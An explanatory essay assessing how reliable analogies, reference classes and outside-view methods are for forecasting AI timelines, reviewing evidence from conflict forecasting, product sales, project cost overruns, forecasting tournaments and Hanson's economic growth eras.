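# How Reliable Are Comparisons with Other Fields for Forecasting AI Difficulty and Timelines?

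## What it means to forecast AI by comparison

Forecasting by comparison means estimating how hard a goal is, or when someone will reach it, from what happened with other goals. People who forecast artificial intelligence do this often. They have compared AI with powered flight, nuclear fusion, the moon landing, famous mathematical conjectures and the human brain, usually to say something about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. There are no earlier cases of AGI, so the histories of other things are the nearest substitute. These comparisons range from passing remarks to statistical models, but all of them are analogies, and philosophers and psychologists have described how analogies go wrong.

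### The parts of an analogy

An analogy has a source, the better-known case, and a target, the case someone wants to know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form, in which someone concludes that the target shares a feature of the source, or has a similar one, because the two are alike in other known respects. Judging AI research by the record of fusion research is a cross-domain analogy because the source and target belong to different fields.

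In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between source and target the positive analogy, and the known differences the negative analogy. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse laid such lists out in a table with one column for each case. Each row shows whether the two cases share a property, while the columns show how the properties within a case are related, for instance whether one causes another. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. How strongly these similarities support his conclusion depends on the relations in the Earth column, such as whether moons or rotation have anything to do with life on Earth.

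Counting similarities does not show how strong an analogy is. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Yet the fact that swans of the same color gather in groups gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica, but cold hinders life, so ancient Mars is more likely to have supported it.

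Paul Bartha's 2010 account requires a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature to be predicted. It also requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. Take the argument that AGI will come quickly once a government pays for it, because the moon landing did. The shared features are money and national priority, so the first question is why money worked for Apollo. If it worked because engineers already understood the physics of rockets and mostly needed to build them, then that understanding is part of the connection, and the comparison fails for AGI to the extent that researchers still lack some basic idea. The many other differences between rockets and software do not matter. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, makes the same point from psychology, arguing that a shared system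 of relations defines an analogy, whether or not the things related are alike.

Many good analogies show only that an idea deserves investigation, but a forecaster needs a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for determining how strongly a list of similarities supports a conclusion.

### Four kinds of comparison

Comparisons with AI carry over different sorts of information: a rank, a frequency, a quantity or a pattern.

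A difficulty comparison ranks an AI goal against some other goal. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic drew a well-known diagram of how hard alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) might be. Its five levels include the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, used this scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He argued that the evidence so far does not rule out an Apollo level of difficulty, and doubted that alignment is quite as hard as P versus NP. Such a ranking doesn't give a date, and its meaning is not entirely clear, since "as hard as Apollo" could mean that the work will resemble Apollo or that it will take as much total effort. If it means total effort, the comparison at least implies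 a budget. *How hard a problem is alignment?* puts the cost of Apollo at roughly $200 billion in today's money.

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the target for their outcomes to inform the forecast. A base rate is how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred in that class. Tom Davidson used four reference classes in a 2021 report on AGI for Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk. One was technologies that transformed work and society, for which Davidson saw two good candidates in the last 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The unadjusted rate is one per 5,000 years, but Davidson argued for a much higher rate today because technology now advances faster. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* describes an analogy as something like a reference class with lower standards, meaning fewer cases and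 weaker similarities. A class of two is close to being an analogy in this sense, and Davidson gave it limited weight for that reason.

An anchor is a quantity from one system that a forecaster uses to estimate what another system will need. Davidson tried using the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years as an anchor, and assumed a 50% chance that AGI would exist by the time developers had used that much to develop a single AI system. To convert this amount of computation into a year, the forecaster must also predict when developers will be able to afford it.

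A forecaster can also carry over the speed and order in which another field advanced. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) does this with mathematics in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by autumn 2026 an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel expects AI research to go the same way, with systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

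Patel's argument is a good case for Bartha's test. The proposed connection is that AI advanced fastest on well-defined problems with checkable answers, where persistence and a wide knowledge of neighboring ideas help. Patel holds that these also help in AI research, and adds a difference that supports the forecast, which is that mathematicians want understanding while AI companies mainly want methods that work. Cindy Wu, a critic, questioned whether the connection holds in AI research. Someone has to define a measure before a system can improve on it, and Wu thinks that most of the job is turning fuzzy goals into measures that a system cannot game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text held back from its training, and that gains on them tend to spread to many tasks. Wu's objection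 still largely applies to abilities without such a measure, and Patel grants that a system able to solve Millennium Prize problems still cannot do a video editor's job.

### The outside view and the inside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of Friday meetings the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He asked all the members to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how long similar teams had taken to finish from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as the others', recalled that about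 40% of those teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average.

They carried on as if nothing had happened. The book took eight more years, the ministry's enthusiasm had faded by then, and nobody ever used it.

The first round of estimates took the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the target: its steps, causes and current state. Fox's recollections supplied an outside view, a forecast from the outcomes of a reference class. The class was other curriculum teams, and the base rates were that 40% failed and the rest took seven to ten years. The story is instructive because Fox knew these figures but did not think of them until someone asked. It is weak evidence for the method, because the figures came from one man's memory and Kahneman himself calls the forecast's accuracy a fluke. Judging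 how outside views perform in general requires larger studies.

Still, we have reason to expect plans to run late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, observed that a building goes up on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, freak weather and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but so is escaping all of them. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The durations of past projects already include the delays from such mishaps, so a forecaster who uses them doesn't have to think of each mishap, as one taking an inside view must.

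Kahneman and Tversky also thought that some forecasting problems are essentially unique, with little or no relevant record, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia. AGI looks more like the leukemia cure than like a textbook. Their partial remedy was to compare a different quantity. Percentage cost overruns, for example, are easier to compare across industries than development costs, because they reflect how realistic planners are. The equivalent for AI would be to ask how late technologists' predicted dates usually are.

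Davidson illustrates an outside view of AGI by imagining someone who went into isolation when AI research began. Since then, this person has learned only how many researchers and how much computation the field uses, and, each year, that AGI does not yet exist. Any other information, such as what current systems can do and which problems remain, belongs to the inside view. Kahneman advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for such details. Writers on AI have since broadened "outside view" to cover trend lines, deference to experts and much else, which is why the Center on Long-Term Risk post recommends dropping the term.

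### Hazard rates and half-lives

Reference classes for AI often consist of goals, some of which people have reached and some of which remain open. The hazard rate is the chance that someone reaches a still-open goal in the next year. The term comes from the statistics of lifetimes, where the event is usually a death or a breakdown; here it is a success. If the hazard rate is constant, a set of open goals shrinks the way a radioactive sample does, and it has a half-life, the time in which people reach half of the goals. With h for the hazard rate, the conversion, which NIST, the US standards agency, gives for the lifetimes of components, is

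h = ln 2 / half-life ≈ 0.693 / half-life

Suppose the half-life is 50 years. Then h is 0.693 / 50, or about 1.4% a year. Out of 100 open goals, people would on average reach 50 in the first 50 years and 25 in the next 50. The chance that any particular goal falls within ten years is 1 − 2^(−10/50), about 13%. The average wait is 1/h, or 72 years, which is longer than the half-life because a few goals stay open for a very long time. (Strictly, h is a continuous rate and the chance over a full year is 1 − e^(−h). At 1.4% the difference is negligible. With a half-life of two years, h is 0.35 and the yearly chance is 29%.)

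Under a constant hazard rate, a goal that has been open for a century is as likely to be achieved next year as one set yesterday. Real classes of goals seldom behave like that, if only because they mix easy goals with hard ones. If a class contains 50 goals with a hazard rate of 10% a year and 50 with a rate of 1%, the average rate starts at 5.5%. After 20 years, about 7 of the easy goals and 41 of the hard ones remain, and the average has dropped to 2.3%, even though no goal has become harder.

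The same question has come up about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent's chance of failing per minute, its hazard rate, is constant throughout a task, so that each agent has its own half-life. In 2026 Ord abandoned this idea and concluded that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot show whether the hazard rate falls during a task or is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Ord had raised the second possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

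### Making the question precise

Ord's minutes are the minutes a human would need for the task, not clock time. Forecasting AGI involves a similar choice of unit. A forecaster can't usefully answer "When will AI arrive?" without first choosing the unit, the goal and the start of the effort.

Small changes in how the goal is defined can change the forecast date substantially. Davidson's definition of AGI requires the software to do the work for no more money than a human would cost. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will set off a burst of rapid improvement and surpass every human expert before 2029, while his median date for full automation is 2040. These forecasts are consistent because they are about different events, and a base rate that suits one may not suit the other.

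The number of years of failure so far depends on the start date. Researchers usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 70 years without AGI by 2026. Someone who thinks early computers were too weak for the attempts to count might start in 2000 and get 26. A longer period of failure is stronger evidence that a goal is hard. In the mixed class above, 20 years without success raise the chance that a goal is one of the hard ones from one half to about six in seven.

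The forecast also depends on whether time is measured in calendar years or by the growth in effort. Suppose that half the goals in some class were reached within 50 years of steady work, and that effort on AI doubles every ten years. If twice the effort brings twice the progress, AI researchers will do the equivalent of those 50 years of work in about 22. Extra researchers may well add less than that, since they can duplicate each other's work or run out of easy ideas, but counting calendar years ignores the growth altogether. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% with time measured in calendar years, 8% by the growth in researchers and 15% by the growth in computation.

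## How accurate forecasts by analogy have been in other fields

Kahneman's textbook team is a single anecdote, but researchers have since gathered better evidence. They have asked people to forecast real events with and without analogies, and have compared forecasts based on reference classes with the actual costs, durations and sales of projects and products. Using past cases systematically usually improved the forecasts, but most of the gains were modest, and several of the studies are so small that a few different answers could change the result.

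### Predicting how conflicts end

People who forecast by analogy may stop looking once they think of one case that supports what they already expect. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure meant to prevent this. An administrator writes a short description of a situation and lists its possible outcomes. Each expert names as many analogies as possible, rates how similar each one is to the target situation, and picks the listed outcome closest to how each analogy turned out. The administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule. In this study, the rule was to use the outcome of the analogy that the expert rated most similar.

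Green and Armstrong tried this on eight real conflicts, which their earlier working paper, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), describes in detail. In one, artists occupied a gallery to demand money from their government. In another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbor's new dam. The rest included a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover. The researchers disguised conflicts that had already happened and threw out answers from experts who recognized them. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes, so random guessing would be right 28% of the time on average.

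| Source of the forecast | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Expert named one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Expert named two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies were more accurate than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts, but the gain varied a lot. Accuracy rose from 50% to 92% in the dam dispute, but only from zero to 8% in the takeover, still below the 25% expected from guessing. In the nurses' dispute, unaided experts were right 73% of the time and structured analogies 57%.

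The fixed rule seems to have helped. The experts' own forecasts, made after they described their analogies, were right 42% of the time, compared with 46% for the rule. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted their analogies, the forecast was right 25% of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, which weakens the comparison. Some experts asked for analogies couldn't think of any, and the researchers counted those 44 forecasts as unaided judgment. The structured group therefore contains only people who knew of a similar conflict, who might forecast better anyway. This difference between the groups probably explains only a small part of the gain. The 44 forecasts were right 34% of the time. If they are included, everyone asked for analogies was right about 42% of the time, compared with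 about 31% for everyone else.

The 60% figure is much less secure. It comes from 23 forecasts across eight conflicts, or about three per conflict. Because each conflict counts equally in the average, changing whether a single forecast was right would typically move the figure by about four percentage points. Even if we treat the 23 forecasts as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 40% to 80%. The group was also self-selected, since membership depended on what the experts remembered, and the researchers had looked at several other ways of dividing the experts. Some of these gave unexpected results. For example, experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

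According to *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, earlier work by Green found that having people act out a conflict reduced forecast error by 47%. Structured analogies reduced it less, by 39%, even among experts who could think of at least two analogies.

### Weaker results in later tests

Armstrong and Green later reported that structured analogies reduced error by an average of 40% across ten comparisons from three studies. Two follow-up studies by other researchers give less reason for confidence.

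In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government programs in an EU country. One program subsidized laptops for students, and the other taught parents about internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgment, and another 20 recalled and rated analogies before making the forecasts themselves. On five questions, such as what share of students would buy a laptop, the average error was 95% of the true value with unaided judgment and 87% with analogies.

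That small gain depends on one question, which was how many weeks it would take for half of the eligible students to join. The answer was three and a half weeks, and the average error on this question was 214% without analogies and 146% with them. On the other questions, the group using analogies did worse, with an average error of 72% against 65%. The experts recalled only about one analogy each, so the study is a poor test of how much several good analogies could help.

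Talking to other people appeared to help far more. Ten experts used the Delphi method, in which participants forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their average error was 69%. Another five experts met in person to compare analogies and agree on a forecast, and their average error was 43%. However, all five were highly expert, and they produced only one group forecast per question. Green and Armstrong had found no gain from collaboration.

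In the second follow-up, *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised description of a real European space mission. Every student answered the two yes-or-no questions correctly, so the comparison rests on a single question, with five possible answers, about what share of its five scientific objectives the mission would achieve. Unaided judgment was right 22.6% of the time, analogies 27.3% and groups discussing analogies 57.1%.

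These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. The first two correspond to 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the number of correct answers did not rise, and the whole gain could have come from students who missed the second session. The group result is consistent with four correct answers out of seven. The same students also used the methods one after another over about a week, so they had already thought about the question twice before they met in groups.

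### One close case or several

Structured analogies were most accurate when the experts knew several cases, even though each forecast used only the closest one. When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 of the experts' analogies, accuracy fell to about 40%. It is therefore unclear whether the extra cases improved the forecasts or whether experts who knew more cases chose better ones. Sales forecasting allows a clearer test because researchers can select the source cases themselves.

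Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, forecast sales of 21 products launched in the US after 1995, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. Their source cases were 23 older products, such as the fax machine and the VCR. They used the Bass model, a standard description of how a product spreads:

new buyers in a year = (p + q × Y/m) × (m − Y)

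Here m is the number of people who will eventually buy and Y is the number who already have. p measures how readily people buy on their own initiative, and q measures how strongly they imitate earlier buyers. Suppose m is 100, p is 0.02 and q is 0.4. Two people buy in the first year, when there is nobody to imitate. Once 50 people have bought, another 11 buy in the following year.

A new product has no sales from which to estimate p and q, so forecasters use values from older products. Goodwin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the older products. They measured the average error for each year as a percentage of the new product's average annual sales.

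| Older products used | Average error |
|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | 69% |
| The most similar one | 65% |
| The three most similar | 59% |
| The five most similar | 53% |
| All 23 | 53% |
| The best one, identifiable only afterward | 30% |

The difference between using the most similar product and using a random one was not statistically significant. The researchers had rated similarity carefully, on 13 attributes including portability and how many days an average earner would have to work to afford the product. They suspect that irrelevant attributes obscured the useful ones. Averaging over more products helped, but most of the benefit came from the first five or six, even when the researchers picked them at random. Many of the products had a good single analogy, and using the best one would have cut the error to 30%, but nobody could have identified it in advance.

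All of these errors are probably too low, because the researchers took m from the actual sales of the new products, which a real forecaster would not have. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) reviewed the wider literature in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* and concluded that no single method is likely to forecast new products accurately.

Imitation was also stronger among the products launched after 1995, perhaps because the internet spread recommendations faster or because prices fell more quickly. Forecasts based on older products therefore tended to set q, the imitation coefficient, too low. A forecaster in 1995 would not have known this, and adding more old products would not have corrected the error, because they all shared it.

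Similarity was more useful in a study of film revenues. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) combined a reference class with a measure of how similar each case was to the target, and this predicted revenue better than regression models did. In a separate test on private-equity investments, a reference class did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. Film studios have plenty of past releases to compare, which may make it easier to learn which similarities matter, but they may not take advantage of this. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* quotes the head of a major studio who typically used one comparable film to forecast revenue and had never used more than two.

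The same article describes an exercise in which a private-equity group expected a return of about 50% on an investment, then compared it with similar deals and found that the most similar ones had returned less than half that. The article presents the lower figure as a more accurate forecast but does not give the investment's actual return. The exercise is good evidence that the group was more optimistic than its own experience justified, but it does not show that the lower figure was right.

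### The costs and durations of projects

Planners of large projects have made the most use of the outside view. In reference class forecasting, they collect finished projects and work out by what percentage each one exceeded its estimate. They then raise the new project's estimate by a percentage, called the uplift, that is large enough to cover a chosen share of the past overruns. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) lists uplifts of 3% to 44% for standard civil engineering and 10% to 200% for developing IT systems. A software planner who used the figures for roads could therefore badly underestimate the budget.

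The method spread quickly among governments. Britain made it compulsory for major projects in 2003, and Flyvbjerg notes that the American Planning Association endorsed it in April 2005.

In *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) collected records of 25 projects, 18 of which had usable figures for the earliest planning stage. They calculated that a planner willing to accept a 50% chance of exceeding the budget would need to add 13% to the cost estimate, and that reducing the chance to 20% would require adding 44%. Planners have traditionally added a fixed allowance instead, often 10%, according to the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. An allowance of 10% would have covered only eight of the 18 Hong Kong projects.

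Flyvbjerg and colleagues checked the method by removing one project at a time, calculating the uplifts from the other 17, and seeing whether these would have covered the removed project. The 50% uplift was enough for exactly nine of the 18 projects, which they took as validation. But any 18 different numbers would give this result, because each of the lower nine is below the median of the other 17 and each of the upper nine is above it. The 80% uplift was enough for 14 projects, and the way they calculated it meant the result could only be 13 or 14. The check would have come out much the same for any set of projects, so it gives no evidence of how well the uplifts would work on later roads.

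Final costs for individual projects ranged from 52% below the estimate to 68% above it, so much uncertainty remains. An uplift can correct a general tendency to underestimate and give planners a realistic idea of the spread, but it doesn't help them predict which roads will be expensive and which will be cheap. The reference class also has to be up to date. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out projects from before 1993 because the government changed its estimating procedure that year and its forecasts improved.

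In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used data from real projects to compare reference class forecasting with the most common alternatives. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time. The alternatives included Monte Carlo simulation, which runs through a project many times using assumed ranges for the cost and duration of its parts, and earned value management, which extrapolates from the work completed so far.

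The gain from reference class forecasting may not be large. In preliminary results from 52 projects, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found that it improved accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points for time and 2.6 for cost (*Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*). They asked project managers which properties made projects similar, then matched projects on one to six of these properties. Matching on one property improved time forecasts by 2.2 points, while matching on five improved them by 6.9. Closer similarity improved accuracy here, unlike in consumer electronics, even though it left fewer projects in each class. A version that took account of the variance within each class made forecasts less accurate than the planners' original ones, by an average of 6.4 points for time. Servranckx and colleagues think it overcorrected and made the estimates too pessimistic.

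Evidence from governments is harder to interpret. In 2012 an official at Britain's transport department told Flyvbjerg and colleagues that costs were under control and that the uplifts had become too high. That could mean that the method had worked, or that its reference class was out of date. Flyvbjerg also developed the method, so independent evaluations deserve more weight. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, points out that the method was meant to correct honest mistakes. Someone who deliberately understates a cost to get a project approved may just as readily choose a reference class that gives a low estimate. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a case study of a budget that used reference classes, argues that trying to remove bias altogether is futile because a project needs some bias to take shape. That doesn't refute the comparisons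 above, since a method can reduce errors without removing their causes.

### Training people to use comparison classes

Forecasting tournaments have tested a less formal version of the method on a much larger scale. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored tournaments in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events. One team, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to receive training. The training included looking for a comparison class, or reference class, and starting from its base rate.

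*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reported that in the tournament's first two years, training in probability, working in teams, and grouping the best forecasters together each made forecasts more accurate. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues, 2016) covered all four years and found that forecasters who received the training, which took less than an hour, scored 6% to 11% better than those who did not.

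These are Brier scores. In its simplest form, a Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, an improvement of 6% to 11% would bring them to between 0.188 and 0.178. That is a good improvement for an hour of training, but it would not make a poor forecaster excellent.

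Because participants were randomly assigned, this is the strongest evidence that training can improve people's forecasts. It is weaker evidence for using comparison classes, because the training also covered updating on new information, averaging different estimates and reviewing past mistakes. Chang and colleagues left the question of which parts worked to later research. Most of the questions also closed within about a year, and skilled tournament forecasters have since underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks.

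### When the method works

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that the experiments supporting the outside view used new cases that were very similar to the old ones. The LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* gives his example that one year's Christmas shopping resembles the last far more than the invention of the internet resembles the invention of agriculture. The objection fits much of the evidence on projects, where planners compared roads with roads. It applies less to the evidence on conflicts, since experts could use any past event that seemed similar, but forecasts of conflicts from structured analogies were still wrong more than half the time.

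The table lists conditions present in at least some of the more successful applications. No study varied them one at a time, so we don't know how much each one matters. Forecasts of AGI dates meet few of these conditions. Forecasts of narrower goals, such as when an AI system will reach a given score on a benchmark, meet more.

| Condition | Where it was present | Do forecasts of AI timelines meet it? |
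|---|---|---|
| Many finished cases | Servranckx and colleagues had 52 completed projects. | No for AGI, which nobody has built before. Often yes for benchmarks and mathematical problems. |
| Same kind of outcome | Every Hong Kong road had an estimated cost and a final cost. | Mostly no for AGI, because definitions differ and the source cases are other technologies. Yes for scores on the same benchmark. |
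| Short horizon | Most tournament questions closed within about a year. | Sometimes, but forecasts of AGI often look a decade or more ahead. |
| Feedback | Tournament forecasters received scores, and planners can compare uplifts with final costs. | Very little for AGI until it arrives. Regular for benchmarks. |
| Stable conditions | Flyvbjerg and colleagues dropped projects from before the 1993 change in procedure. | No. The number of researchers and the computation they use have grown quickly, so older cases may mislead. |

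## Choosing the past cases to compare with

Someone forecasting AGI from past cases first has to decide what sort of event its arrival would be, and different defensible answers lead to forecasts ranging from "within decades" to "never". A planner estimating the cost of a road in Hong Kong, by contrast, can look up other roads in Hong Kong.

### The reference class problem

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures could be true, so a doctor's forecast for John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, would depend on which group the doctor compared him with. Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, often with different base rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

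The natural response is to look for English people with tuberculosis. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach generalized this into a rule to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The rule works well where records are plentiful, but every added property leaves fewer cases, until the class contains only John Smith. It also gives no answer if there are good records on English people and on tuberculosis patients but none on English tuberculosis patients. For AGI, the narrowest class would be earlier AGIs, but none exist, and there are many ways to broaden the class.

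Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every informative account of probability has its own version of the reference class problem. Philosophers have often treated it as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. If a probability is instead a share of equally possible cases, someone has to choose the set of possibilities. If it is the tendency of a setup to produce a result, someone has to say which features define the setup. People who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief can simply pick a number, but then their theory doesn't explain why anyone should act on it. If they justify the number by past frequencies, they have to choose a class too.

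Hájek's remedy is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The chance of harm given that Smith is English and the chance given that he has tuberculosis are then different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell Smith which one to act on.

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem of choosing which past cases to compare with when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single event. If two ways of classifying patients give different risks for thousands of people, the outcomes will show which is more accurate. AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters can't test their choice of past cases this way.

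Here are some classes that AGI could belong to:

| Class | Examples | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to much faster economic growth | Farming, industry | Makes a transformation this century plausible |
| Prophecies of a new world | Religious predictions of the apocalypse | Suggests that it will never happen |
| Changes in the process that designs things | The origin of life, the start of human design | Suggests a huge change but gives no date |
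| Technical goals still open after decades of work | Commercial fusion power | Later |
| Intellectual tasks that AI has mastered | Go, olympiad mathematics | Sooner |

The last two classes are defined by their outcomes, so a list of goals that are still open after decades will always make progress look slow, and a list of tasks that AI has mastered will always make it look fast. Davidson selected his four classes more carefully and derived yearly probabilities of AGI from them, but the selection still depended on his judgment.

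### Hanson's growth eras

*Outside View of Singularity* (2008), by the economist Robin Hanson, is one of the best-known arguments for using a reference class to forecast AI. Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a sudden jump in the rate of growth. He observed that most people who write about a possible singularity imagine in detail how it would happen. Errors build up quickly in that kind of reasoning, so he looked at earlier jumps instead. He warned readers to expect excuses for why the next jump would be an exception, just as people had once argued that the old rules did not apply to internet companies.

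The numbers come from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He fitted curves to 54 estimates of world economic output over two million years. Nobody kept accounts for most of that time, so the older figures are based on population estimates, assuming that most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson's preferred model has three eras of steady growth, and he added the growth of animal brains as an earlier one.

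| Era | Became dominant | Doubling time | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times |

(The date for industry looks odd because the model treats the change from farming as very gradual. In 2020 the new kind of growth contributes more to output than the old kind for the first time.)

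If the next era speeds growth up by as much as one of these three did, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Three cases are too few to give a precise estimate, though Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". If the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four. It therefore has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the other three, and it could fall far outside. If animal brains are excluded because their growth was not economic growth, only two cases remain and the chance rises to two thirds.

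That calculation also assumes a particular division of history into eras. Hanson's other model adds four growth curves together and splits the industrial era into two periods, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. It fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but its forecasts for the next doubling time range from about three weeks to four years. Across both models, the longest forecast doubling time is about 160 times the shortest. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, points out that the historical speed-up could reflect continuous acceleration, in which case there may be no separate eras to count.

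Forecasts that assume continuous acceleration can also go wrong. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted world population data to an accelerating curve that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The growth rate of world population peaked later that decade and has fallen since.

Hanson's dates are even less certain than his growth rates. He assumed that an era ends once it has produced as much growth as some earlier era did, and he tried different ways of measuring this. These gave ten possible dates for the next transition, from 1963 to 2162, three of which had already passed. By 2008 he was describing the transition as "perhaps overdue".

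He also checked what the models would have predicted in 1900. The preferred one forecast that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, and the simpler one forecast 35-fold. Output grew 37-fold. Industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so even the better result doesn't show that the method could have predicted a new era before it began. The preferred model has not done well since publication either. Around 2020, when the old and new kinds of growth contribute equally in the model, its growth rate is the average of the two, about 5.5% a year. The world economy has averaged 3% to 4% growth a year since 2000, depending on how economists convert currencies.

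Growth has accelerated enormously more than once, so its recent steadiness is a poor reason to rule out another jump. The three speed-ups don't show that AI will cause the next one or when it will come. Hanson sometimes put the result cautiously. His first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years for the new doubling time, and the abstract of a later version says only that history "weakly suggests" one measured in days.

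### Similarity without a shared cause

Yudkowsky rejected reasoning from resemblance in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), arguing that no law of nature requires two things that share one property to share another. A computer chip adds numbers because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because it resembles an abacus. They could explain this to someone who had never seen an abacus. If the chip gives the wrong sum, an engineer can look for the faulty step, which isn't possible for someone who builds a machine to resemble something intelligent and finds that it isn't intelligent.

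Yudkowsky's main example was researchers who expected a neural network to become intelligent because the brain is also a large network of simple connected units. He thought this would fail unless the network resembled a human brain as closely as human brains resemble one another. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and they are nowhere near that similar to a brain. A commenter on the post later observed that the passage had aged poorly.

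The argument is still partly right. Resemblance to the brain was not enough to make a network capable, since early networks had the same resemblance and could do very little. But the resemblance was still evidence, though weak, because it pointed toward an approach that eventually worked. Another commenter had made the general point in 2008 that similar features often come from similar causes, which gives an analogy some weight until someone finds a relevant difference.

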